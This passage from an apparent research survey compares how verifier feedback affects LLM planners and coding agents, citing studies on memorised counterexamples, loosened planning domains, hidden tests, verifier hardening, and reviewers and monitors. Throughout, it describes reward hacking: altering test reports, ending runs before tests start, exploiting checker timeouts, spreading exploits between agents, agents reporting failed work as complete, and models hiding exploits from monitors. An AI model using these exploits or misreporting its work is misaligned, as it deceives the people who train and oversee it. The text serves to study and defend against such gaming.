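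Belcamino and colleagues' reward gives partial credit, although they call it binary. A plan earns 1 if it reaches the goal, 0.1 if it runs without reaching it, 0 if it has a syntax error, and −0.1 if it violates a precondition. In the three-block task, picking up B and putting it down again would earn 0.1, while the four-step plan above would earn −0.1, less than a plan with a syntax error.

In the new domains, the models mostly produced legal actions that looped or wandered. Although the VAL reward appears to encourage legal but useless plans, it wasn't the cause, because models that never received it failed in the same way. The experiment used one small model and a single run of each version, with no truly binary reward for comparison.

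### A property that must hold in every state

A model can also write a program that guides a search and has to work on many planning tasks. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for heuristics, functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. With a good enough heuristic $h$, a planner can use hill climbing, where it always moves to a state with a lower value of $h$ and never backtracks. It gets stuck if no available move lowers the value.

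Pereira and colleagues therefore looked for heuristics with a property called *direct*. Start at the initial state and consider every state that the planner could reach through moves that lower $h$. Each of these states, unless it is a goal, must have a next state $s'$ with

$$h(s') < h(s)$$

Their verifier follows these paths through the training tasks and stops at the first violation. It returns the violating state, its value, and the values of all states one move away. The model then writes a new heuristic. This is counterexample-guided synthesis with a language model as the synthesiser.

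One Blocksworld repair shows what the model can learn from such a reply. Block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. The first heuristic gave this state a value of 4. Lifting either upper block raised the value to 5, because the heuristic added a penalty for the other block being in the way only after the lift. Hill climbing would therefore have been stuck at the start.

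The final heuristic builds a graph showing which misplaced blocks obstruct each other and adds a penalty for each cycle. The starting state now scores 6, so either of the two moves that lead to a state scoring 5 is an improvement. The rule applies to any blocks that obstruct each other, not only to these four.

Across ten domains with three runs each, the model needed an average of 3.4 candidates per run to pass all the training tasks. An earlier method always generates 25 and keeps the one that solves the most training tasks. Some of the difference comes from stopping as soon as a candidate passes. But the new heuristics also worked better on the 900 test tasks, most of which were much larger than the training tasks. They solved an average of 623 using only hill climbing, compared with 573 for the earlier method, which used a search that can backtrack.

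Only one of the 2,700 test runs got stuck. About 830 others ran out of time, so some might have got stuck later. Each run also followed only one path, while the property covers all improving paths. Even so, a heuristic that had only memorised the training states would have got stuck far more often.

A general property is harder to satisfy by memorising than a list of cases. If the model had returned 6 for that exact arrangement of four blocks and changed nothing else, the verifier would soon have found another pair of blocks in each other's way, and the model had only ten repairs. A patch may also create a new violation, because raising the value of one state can leave an earlier state without an improving move. An ordinary test checks only one output, so a special case written to pass it usually doesn't affect the other tests.

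The protection isn't complete, because the training set is finite and a large enough table of states and values could pass. The verifier also has a checker flaw. It accepts the heuristic for a task if it finds no violation within 30 seconds, so a heuristic that ran slowly enough could pass without being direct. Given the strong test results, this probably didn't happen often, but a reply that mentioned the time limit could point a model towards the flaw.

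Pereira and colleagues also tried replacing the counterexample with a report of which training task the search had failed to solve and how many states it had examined. The resulting heuristics solved only 412 test tasks by hill climbing but about 573 with backtracking. This version also changed the aim, because it asked for heuristics that worked with a backtracking search. We therefore can't tell from it how well the model would have done if it had aimed for the original property with only pass-or-fail feedback.

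### Corrections stored as a list

*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLR-Bench, a benchmark in which agents can pass the practice tasks by memorising. For example, an agent might have to write a program that counts flight segments except those in "review queue B8". It learns that Lufthansa belongs to this queue. During practice, the feedback reveals that Thai Airways also belongs but ITA Airways does not. The hidden rule is that the queue contains the founding members of Star Alliance, an airline group. The test includes other founding members, such as United Airlines, and similar airlines that aren't in the queue.

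A program that simply lists Lufthansa and Thai Airways passes the practice tasks but gets United wrong. Qiu and colleagues measured this kind of memorisation with rule tests. To get the right total in each test, the program must treat two new members and seven non-members correctly. The benchmark has 80 hidden rules, and the agents had up to three attempts at each practice task.

The agents' weights stayed fixed, and each agent kept notes that it updated after every attempt. With GPT-6-Luna, the weaker of two models, none of the six note-taking methods improved overall accuracy by more than 5 percentage points over an agent that learned nothing. One method, ACE, passed 95% of the practice levels but solved only 8% of the rule tests. Its programs excluded the member revealed in practice 92.5% of the time and unseen members 12.2% of the time. After the airline task, its notes said to "apply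 membership by the exact airline value".

The stronger GPT-6-Sol did much better with ACE and another method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. The table also gives results for simply keeping the model's old programs and all the feedback in the prompt.

| Measure | GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Rule tests solved with the two methods | About 8% | 59–60% |
| Rule tests solved with the raw history | 13% | 49% |
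| Unseen members excluded with the two methods | About 12% | 68–76% |
| Unseen members excluded with the raw history | 20% | 68% |

Whether an agent generalises depends partly on the model, since both models received the same kind of counterexamples, and partly on the agent's notes. The resulting programs excluded 89% of the unseen group members when the notes included the group's name or a list of its members, but only 9% when the notes contained just the cases from practice.

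GPT-6-Luna's caution is partly defensible, because many rules fit two members and one non-member. When Qiu and colleagues told the agents that each label stood for a well-known group, accuracy with GPT-6-Luna rose by 14.5 to 16.5 points for the three best methods. GPT-6-Luna could often identify the group, but without that hint it hadn't treated the label as standing for one.

More counterexamples didn't fix this. In another version, practice revealed another member from the second attempt onward, so a list based on the first reply failed again. ACE learned to exclude the new member in 93.5% of cases, but excluded the one remaining unseen member in only 9.5%, slightly less than before. With the raw history in the prompt instead of notes, exclusion of the unseen member rose from 19.5% to 42%. Turning the feedback into notes seems to have discarded the evidence that lists don't work.

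A stronger model can also generalise too far. With GPT-6-Sol and the GEPA method, programs excluded 48% of the unseen members but kept only 66% of the non-members they should have counted. Qiu and colleagues ran each condition once per set of tasks. Their benchmark shows when models memorise counterexamples, but because all the agents received detailed feedback, it does not show whether models would generalise better or worse from pass/fail replies.

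### Patterns that no list can match

A verifier that checks every case makes this kind of list useless. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models had to work out a hidden regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `(ab*)*` matches any sequence of blocks, each an "a" followed by any number of "b"s. The verifier compared the proposed pattern with the hidden one over all possible strings and returned strings that only one of them matched. Most interesting patterns match infinitely many strings, so a model can't pass by listing the ones it has seen.

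Liu and colleagues grouped the patterns by how deeply each one nested the repetition operator `*`. The hardest group contained 21 patterns, and the model attempted each three times.

| Method | Success on the hardest group |
|---|---|
| Random labelled strings | 3.2% |
| Counterexamples | 23.8% |
| Counterexamples, with reflection and repair | 38.1% |

For reflection, the model explained what was wrong with its last attempt, and for repair, it retried until the pattern fitted all the strings seen so far. Counterexamples alone account for more than half of the improvement. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, reached 85.7% with the full method.

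The baseline used random examples, so the results show that the model learns more from a string chosen to expose an error than from a random one. They don't measure how well it would have done with binary feedback, which would have told it only that each pattern was wrong.

The form of the counterexamples also mattered. The verifier could group similar strings, so that `S[0-9]#run` stood for ten strings differing only in one digit. At medium difficulty, this grouping raised the success rate from 47.6% to 85.7%, although each figure comes from only 21 runs. A grouped counterexample shows that the particular digit is irrelevant. Liu and colleagues also found that the models wrote long, overly specific patterns mostly when they had few examples. As counterexamples accumulated, such patterns stopped fitting and the models wrote more general ones. Theory predicts this result when the verifier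 doesn't run out of new cases.

### Memorising is not the same as exploiting

A model memorises when it stores particular cases instead of a rule that covers them. It exploits a gap when its wrong answer passes the verifier. The ACE programs that listed two airlines probably did both, since they passed practice without handling the other members of the group. But a model can also memorise without exploiting a gap, or exploit a gap without memorising.

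The planners that scored zero in new domains had memorised a great deal about the old ones, but they exploited nothing, because VAL rejected their plans. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced VAL with GPT-4 as the verifier, it approved 92 of 100 final plans, and 38 of those 92 were invalid. By the broad definition, these invalid plans, 41% of those approved, exploited a checker flaw, although the model that wrote them had memorised nothing and probably wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

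Memorising corrections can help a model plan for new problems. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) stored exact corrections in a model's prompt. When a practice plan went through a wall, their method found the first illegal step and added the legal moves from that cell to the prompt. After 60 practice problems on a small grid, 89% of the plans for new problems broke no rules, compared with 40% before the corrections and 59% for the best alternative method.

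The new problems had different starting points and goals, but if the walls stayed in the same places, a stored correction remained true and the model could reuse it without generalising. In Blocksworld, where the arrangement of blocks keeps changing, the same method raised success from 48% to 66%, which suggests that the model also learned something more general there. Whether a stored case does harm depends on whether the task requires a more general rule.

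### When the planning domain is wrong

VAL checks a plan only against the rules in the domain file. Suppose the file's author forgets to require that a block be clear before the arm picks it up. The four-step plan that failed earlier would then pass. The arm picks up A with C still on top, stacks A on B, picks up B and stacks it on C. In VAL's final state, A is on B, B is on C and C is on A, which is impossible with real blocks. The plan exploits a coverage gap because no rule in the domain excludes it.

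As with a faulty theorem, detailed feedback probably wouldn't help a model much in finding this gap if the rules were already in its prompt. It would help more if the model knew only the names of the actions and had to learn the rules from VAL's errors.

The danger is greater if the model writes the domain itself. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) asked models to turn written descriptions into PDDL domains. In one version of the method, VAL tested each domain on at most ten plans known to be correct. If a plan failed, the model was given VAL's error and revised the domain.

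This check finds rules that are too strict, but not rules that are too loose. The model can respond to an unmet precondition by deleting it, just as it could delete an unproved Dafny postcondition. The loosened rules will still allow every correct plan, but they will also allow many incorrect ones.

For the final evaluation, Oswald and colleagues used a score that checks both directions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|P \cap V'|}{|P|} + \frac{|P' \cap V|}{|P'|}\right)$$

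Here $P$ is a sample of plans from the true domain, and $V'$ is the set of plans valid in the model's domain. $P'$ is a sample of plans from the model's domain, and $V$ is the set of plans valid in the true domain. If a model deletes a precondition, the first fraction can be 1 while the second is much lower. If the fractions are 1 and 0.25, for example, the score is 0.625.

They also tried a simpler kind of feedback based on landmarks. A landmark is a set of actions, and every correct plan must use at least one of them. In the three-block task, every correct plan must lift C off A. The impossible plan never does, so a landmark message would expose the missing rule, while VAL's errors on correct plans would not.

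| Model | No feedback | VAL errors | Landmark messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 44% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46% | 58% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 64% | 71% |

The table gives average scores across eight domains when the model received one randomly chosen message per round. Landmarks did at least as well as the more detailed VAL errors, perhaps because landmarks can catch rules that are too loose. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and Oswald and colleagues report only the combined score.

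One result does look like loosened rules. In a domain based on checkers, GPT-5 nano averaged 50% with almost no variation over 20 trials when it received both kinds of feedback and searched over several revisions. A domain that accepted every correct plan but whose own plans were all wrong would score exactly 50%. A domain that was far too strict could in principle get the same score, but the feedback discouraged strict rules. This interpretation is a guess based on one number, and the model may not have loosened any rule on purpose.

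Comparing a domain with the world it describes can reveal missing rules. In the *VLMFP framework example*, a model wrote a domain for crossing a grid with holes in the ice. Actions that worked in this domain failed in the simulator, so the model added a condition about ice holes. The revised rule for moving down stops a plan from crossing a hole, but it isn't quite the intended rule because it forbids leaving a hole rather than entering one.

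Much planning happens without a simulator. A verifier for travel plans might check the dates and the budget but not whether the traveller can reach a restaurant before it closes. If the verifier reports that a plan is 40 euros over budget, a model could look for a cheaper hotel or leave out the taxi from the airport. Both changes would satisfy the budget, but leaving out the taxi might strand the traveller.

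No published study seems to have measured how often planners exploit gaps in the specification at different levels of feedback. The existing comparisons measure success instead. Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) found in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* that revising model-written PDDL with feedback from a solver and a validator helped smaller open models. *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026) reports better scores on two optimisation problems when a model saw the history of the search as well as its solutions.

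The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could delete one precondition from each of a set of PDDL domains, describe the true rules to the model in words, and give it either pass/fail replies or VAL's full errors from the edited domain. They could then find every exploit by running VAL again with the original domain and picking out the plans that passed in the edited domain but fail in the original.

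## How can feedback stay informative without rewarding exploits?

A model needs some detail about a failure to repair it, but different tests can determine the reward. If feedback reveals that a program is wrong for the year 1900, a hidden test for 2100 can determine whether the repair is rewarded. This separation works well against coverage gaps but does little about wrong requirements or checker flaws, which need other defences.

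### Feedback from public tests, reward from private ones

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama 3.1 models on competitive programming problems that came with two sets of tests. Each training session followed the same steps:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a program.
2. The verifier runs the public tests. If any fail, the model receives the input, the expected output and the program's output or error, and tries again.
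3. The session ends when a program passes the public tests, or after three attempts.
4. The verifier runs the private tests too. The final program earns 1 if it passes every test in both sets and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the public test is 1900 and the private tests are 1800, 2000 and 2100. A program that makes an exception only for 1900 passes the public test, which ends the session, but it fails on 1800 and 2100 and earns −1. The calendar rule earns 1. Gehring and colleagues split the tests this way partly so that a model couldn't earn reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

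On 165 test problems, training raised the share solved from 10.5% to 16.0% for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the model with 70 billion. The smaller model reached only 10.9% when its training replaced the test results with "Give it another try". That version always made three attempts, even if an earlier program had passed the public tests, so it may sometimes have replaced a correct program with a wrong one. But the trained models clearly used the content of the feedback, because they repaired far fewer programs when they received errors from an unrelated problem.

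The private tests helped decide these scores, so special cases for the public tests can't explain the gains. But Gehring and colleagues didn't measure exploits. They could have counted the programs that passed the public tests and failed the private ones, although Khalifa and colleagues caution that such a failure doesn't prove an exploit. In their own tests on ordinary coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues also had a monitoring model read the programs.

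Hiding the private tests from the models seems to have hurt their scores little, even though most problems had only one or two public tests. When the trained models could also see failures from private tests, the larger model's score rose by about 3 points on both sets of problems, while the smaller model's rose by 1 point on one set and fell by 1.6 on the other.

The split doesn't stop `year % 4 == 0` from earning the full reward if neither set contains a century year. A program that ends the run before any test starts could also pass both sets. A wrong public test is worse, because the feedback can teach the model the error. If the test expects True for 1900 and the private tests follow the calendar, only the calendar rule with an exception for 1900 earns the full reward, and the feedback shows the model exactly which exception to write. The private tests also gradually become less useful,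 because each reward reveals a little about them. The Ladder addresses the same kind of leak by reporting only clear improvements.

Feedback must also keep the private tests hidden in practice. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes across 114 training environments during one run. It found that SWE-rebench V2, an openly available environment, returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and that another environment exposed the correct fix in the project's version history. *CodeLift* (2026) separates feedback from reward more strictly. When an agent runs its own tests, the system saves a copy of the agent's code and later scores that copy with reference tests. The output of the agent's tests never affects the reward, so the agent gains nothing by writing easy tests.

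### Stronger tests and better sources

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. They first traced which lines of code affect the correct patch or depend on it, and had a language model write tests for any such lines that the existing tests didn't reach. They then had a model write faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those patches. Because stricter tests can easily reject correct patches too, they also loosened the new tests that did so.

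Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches didn't convert a password to text before giving it to a function that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it didn't expose the error.

Some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistaken, because language models decided by majority vote which altered patches were equivalent to the correct one. Earlier audits found that only about half of the short programs rejected by larger test suites were wrong. However, *Probe to Generate* (2026) cites a higher estimate for the same benchmark, that 29.6% of passing patches behave incorrectly. These figures concern evaluation. In training, Zhang's much larger test suite did not measurably improve accuracy.

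Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, combined hidden tests with fresh ones. Their benchmark has 69 long programming projects in which an agent keeps extending its own code. Many steps come with public checks, but the verifier grades mostly on other cases. When the task is to make a library faster, the verifier generates inputs at grading time and uses different ones for correctness and speed, so stored outputs don't help. Where the official tests for a standard are public, the verifier also uses altered versions of them with new expected answers.

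To prevent wrong requirements, the instructions and the tests were both derived from one existing source, such as a language standard or the recorded behaviour of the original program. Experts then compared the instructions with the tests in two rounds of review. This should help more than extra tests by the same author, because a comparison with something written independently can reveal the author's misunderstanding.

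Hidden grading leaves agents with less information to work from. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and in 52% of failed steps they reported the work as complete without naming any fault. One Claude Fable 5.1 run passed every public test for a web page layout engine but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included two cases that checked this sizing, while the hidden tests included 22.

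Successful runs of the same steps more often compared their output with an independent reference, such as the original application. This suggests letting the agent query a reference program on inputs it chooses, which would give richer feedback without exposing the graded tests. Counterexamples would then never run out, as in the synthesis theory. The agent must not be able to submit the reference program itself, which is one reason the *Multi-step SWE* verifiers scan for copied code.

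### Repairing the checker

No set of test inputs can fix a checker that the submitted program controls. *Multi-step SWE* therefore attacked its own verifiers. After each successful attack, it added a check and confirmed that the check stopped the attack but still accepted the reference solution. The Dafny integrity audit likewise blocks known ways around a proof.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They moved grading to a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's output files. One model then searched for exploits with access to the checker's source code, and another patched them, for up to 15 rounds. A patch took effect only if a reviewing model approved it, known honest solutions still passed, and a model with no hints could still solve the task.

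A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, hardened 102 command-line tasks, and stronger models then tried to break them. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 5.

| Stage | Ordinary attempts | Attacks without the checker's source | Attacks with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After the repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

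The attackers were told to cheat, so these rates measure how well they can cheat, not how inclined they are to do it. The last two columns are still unusually good evidence of how information affects attacks, because the model, the tasks and the goal stayed the same. In the repaired environments, seeing the source code made attacks about five times as likely to succeed. This fits the prediction that detail matters for exploiting checker flaws when it reveals how the checker works, although source code reveals far more than a failing test does.

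Without the three safeguards, attacks with the source succeeded 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%, but the repairs also rejected honest work, and success on ordinary attempts dropped to 71.2%. A single validated repair based on attacks collected in advance wasn't enough either, since attacks with the source still succeeded 83.3% of the time. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training another model, similarly describes many exploits that had not shown up in training and that the existing cleanup did not cover.

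### Reviewers who see the verdict

A separate model can also review each program before anyone accepts it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) while studying how exploits spread between agents. They trained models that exploited known flaws in a testing framework, then had them share code or plans with models without that training. They counted a program as an exploit if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the flawed verifier and failed a stricter one.

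Reviewers blocked most of the exploits. When the researchers added a line stating that all tests had passed, most reviewers accepted more of them. Every exploit passes the tests by definition, so the line gave reviewers no reason to trust the code. A bare verdict can therefore mislead a reviewer, even though it gives the model that wrote the program almost no information about how to cheat.

A related experiment shows how much models differ in how often they submit exploits. An aggregator model saw four programs for the same task, each marked as passed or failed, and wrote the team's final answer. One program came from a model trained to exploit the flaws. The table gives the share of final answers that were exploits on tasks where only that program passed.

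| Aggregator | Exploit that alters the test report | Exploit that ends the run early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 2.1% |

When at least one of the other programs also passed, the rate was below 1% for every aggregator. All the aggregators saw the verdicts, so this experiment can't show how much the verdicts contributed.

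Stricter reviewers have a cost. Several let through no exploits or almost none when their rejections went back to the coding agents, but even these rejected some genuine solutions. If a reviewer accepts a share $a_H$ of exploits and a share $a_N$ of other passing answers, the share of exploits among passing answers changes from $q$ to

$$q' = \frac{a_H\,q}{a_H\,q + a_N(1-q)}$$

In the earlier invented case, 12 of the 60 passing answers were exploits. A reviewer that accepts 10% of exploits and 80% of correct answers would cut the share of exploits from 20% to 3%, but would also reject about 10 correct answers. If seeing the verdict led the reviewer to accept 30% of exploits, the share would be 8.6%.

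When a reviewer rejected an agent's work, Hu and colleagues gave the agent the reviewer's comments explaining why and let it try again. Every reviewer still reduced the number of exploits in the final output. Nobody trained the agents on those comments, so we don't know whether such training would eventually teach them to write exploits that reviewers miss.

Feedback from the flawed verifier was more worrying. After seeing three or ten programs from a model that altered test reports, GPT-5.5 produced exploits in less than 1% of first attempts. When a first attempt failed and GPT-5.5 received the error trace, it then produced an exploit in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. These later figures cover only tasks it had already failed and combine the effect of the trace with that of extra attempts, so they can't isolate the effect of more detailed feedback.

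### What verdicts cannot reveal

A useful reviewer contributes knowledge that the verifier lacks. Moya and colleagues show mathematically why this is necessary. Here $p$ and $q$ are again the acceptance rate and the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so the model is correct with probability $p(1-q)$. Training raises $p$. It also makes the model less accurate whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

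where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the accuracy lost as exploits take a larger share of the passes, and the right side is the accuracy gained from passing more often. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward improves by 10 points but correct answers fall from 40% to 36%.

Two factors determine whether $q$ grows. First, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour exploits even more. Second, exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the passes, so they become harder to displace once they are common.

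The central result is that the verifier's record can't identify which accepted answers are wrong. For any method of labelling them, and any accepted answer $y$ to a task $x$, there is an assignment of correctness $c$ that fits everything the verifier has reported and for which

$$\Pr\big(\hat{c}(x,y) \ne c(x,y)\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the method's label. The proof imagines two worlds that differ in whether $y$ is correct. The verifier accepts $y$ in both, so the records look the same, and a label that is right in one world is wrong in the other. By similar reasoning, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct answers.

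More detailed reports from the original four leap-year tests couldn't distinguish the calendar rule from a list of the tested years. A test for 2020 could, and so could a reader who knows the calendar. The theorem rules out only methods that use no information beyond the verifier's record. It also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, but many test suites reject some correct answers.

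Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are really correct. Their correction to training has three parts:

1. Find the change in the weights that would make the audited exploits less likely.
2. Remove any part of that change that would alter how fast the acceptance rate is rising.
3. Add what remains to the ordinary update.

Because the correction leaves the overall acceptance rate alone, any probability it takes from exploits has to go to correct answers.

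The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, with a task of replacing digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

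The improvement is large, but the case was very easy. There was one obvious exploit, so a few audits could represent the rest, and every audit was correct. The theorem behind the correction assumes that the audits cover all the exploits the model produces. In software, audits could miss an unfamiliar exploit, and checking a quarter of all passing patches by hand would be very expensive.

### Why a fixed verifier may not last

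*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, because a verifier only approximates what someone wants and more capable models are better at finding where the two differ. It says verifiers should be scalable enough for training, faithful to the intended task and robust against gaming, but finds that most have only two of these qualities. Unit tests scale well and are fairly robust but narrow, while judgements by language models are broader but easier to game. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow.

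The team had hardened its training environments, which removed much of the benefit of tampering, but attempts that retrieved an existing solution still passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The monitor described earlier targeted behaviour like this by recording commands, network access and edits, and penalising suspicious patterns. An AI reviewer regularly searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added recurring ones to the list of patterns.

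Training with the monitor in the reward nearly eliminated suspect passes, by the monitor's own count. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while clean passes fell sharply late in training. But Deng and colleagues note that models may learn to hide their exploits from a monitor used in the reward. Monitoring actions instead of stated reasoning should make such hiding harder, though a model could still find a shortcut that isn't on the monitor's list.

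Monitoring can't repair a wrong requirement, so the team also had a model judge whether each task's tests matched its instructions. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved results on two benchmarks and left results on a third about the same. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, which strengthens the earlier worry about giving extra credit for tests that few attempts pass.

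When models were trained to write web pages, judges that saw only code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models learned to pad it. A judge that clicked through the running page closed this gap, giving better results without the longer code.

The claim about all fixed rewards goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments covered particular models during training and did not test increasingly capable models against one unchanged verifier. Some fixed verifiers should also remain reliable as models improve. For example, a program that checks whether two regular expressions agree on every possible string leaves no coverage gap for a stronger model to find. The argument is more convincing for ordinary software, where nobody has written down everything the user wants.

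### How the designs compare

The table compares each design against the three kinds of gap. It includes the option to report a faulty test, which the experiments with impossible tasks examined.

| Design | Coverage gap | Wrong requirement | Checker flaw | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for feedback, private tests for reward | Closes gaps in the public tests only | No help, and a wrong public test still affects the reward | No help | Gehring and colleagues: 16.0% solved with feedback, 10.9% without; exploits not measured | A second set of tests |
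| Strengthened tests | Narrows it | Helps only if someone also loosens overly strict tests | No help | Yu and colleagues: 19.8% of passing patches rejected | Some correct work may fail |
| Fresh tests and instructions from one independent source | Narrows it | Makes it less likely | No help | *Multi-step SWE*: a design without a controlled comparison | Expert review, and less feedback for agents |
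| Option to report a faulty test | No help | Gives the agent an honest way out | No help | Far fewer exploits by GPT-5 on impossible repository tasks | A fairly small loss on ordinary tasks |
| Separate sandbox and repeated repairs | Closes gaps that attackers find | No help | Strongest defence, but incomplete | Zeng and colleagues: attacks with the source fell from 99.3% to 63.1% | Ordinary success fell by 2 points, or by 22 without safeguards |
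| Separate reviewer | Can catch special cases | Can help if the reviewer knows the intended task | Catches most known tricks | Hu and colleagues: most exploits blocked, but more accepted when reviewers saw the verdict | Some genuine solutions rejected |
| Audited corrections | Helps where audits cover the exploit | Helps only with wrong answers that pass | Helps where audits cover the exploit | Moya and colleagues: 95.2% correct against 2.2%, on a toy task | Reliable labels for many accepted answers |
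| Monitor that changes during training | Catches listed shortcuts | Needs a separate filter for faulty tasks | Catches listed shortcuts | *The Verification Horizon*: suspect passes fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of attempts, by the monitor's own count | Continual review, and a risk that models learn to hide exploits |
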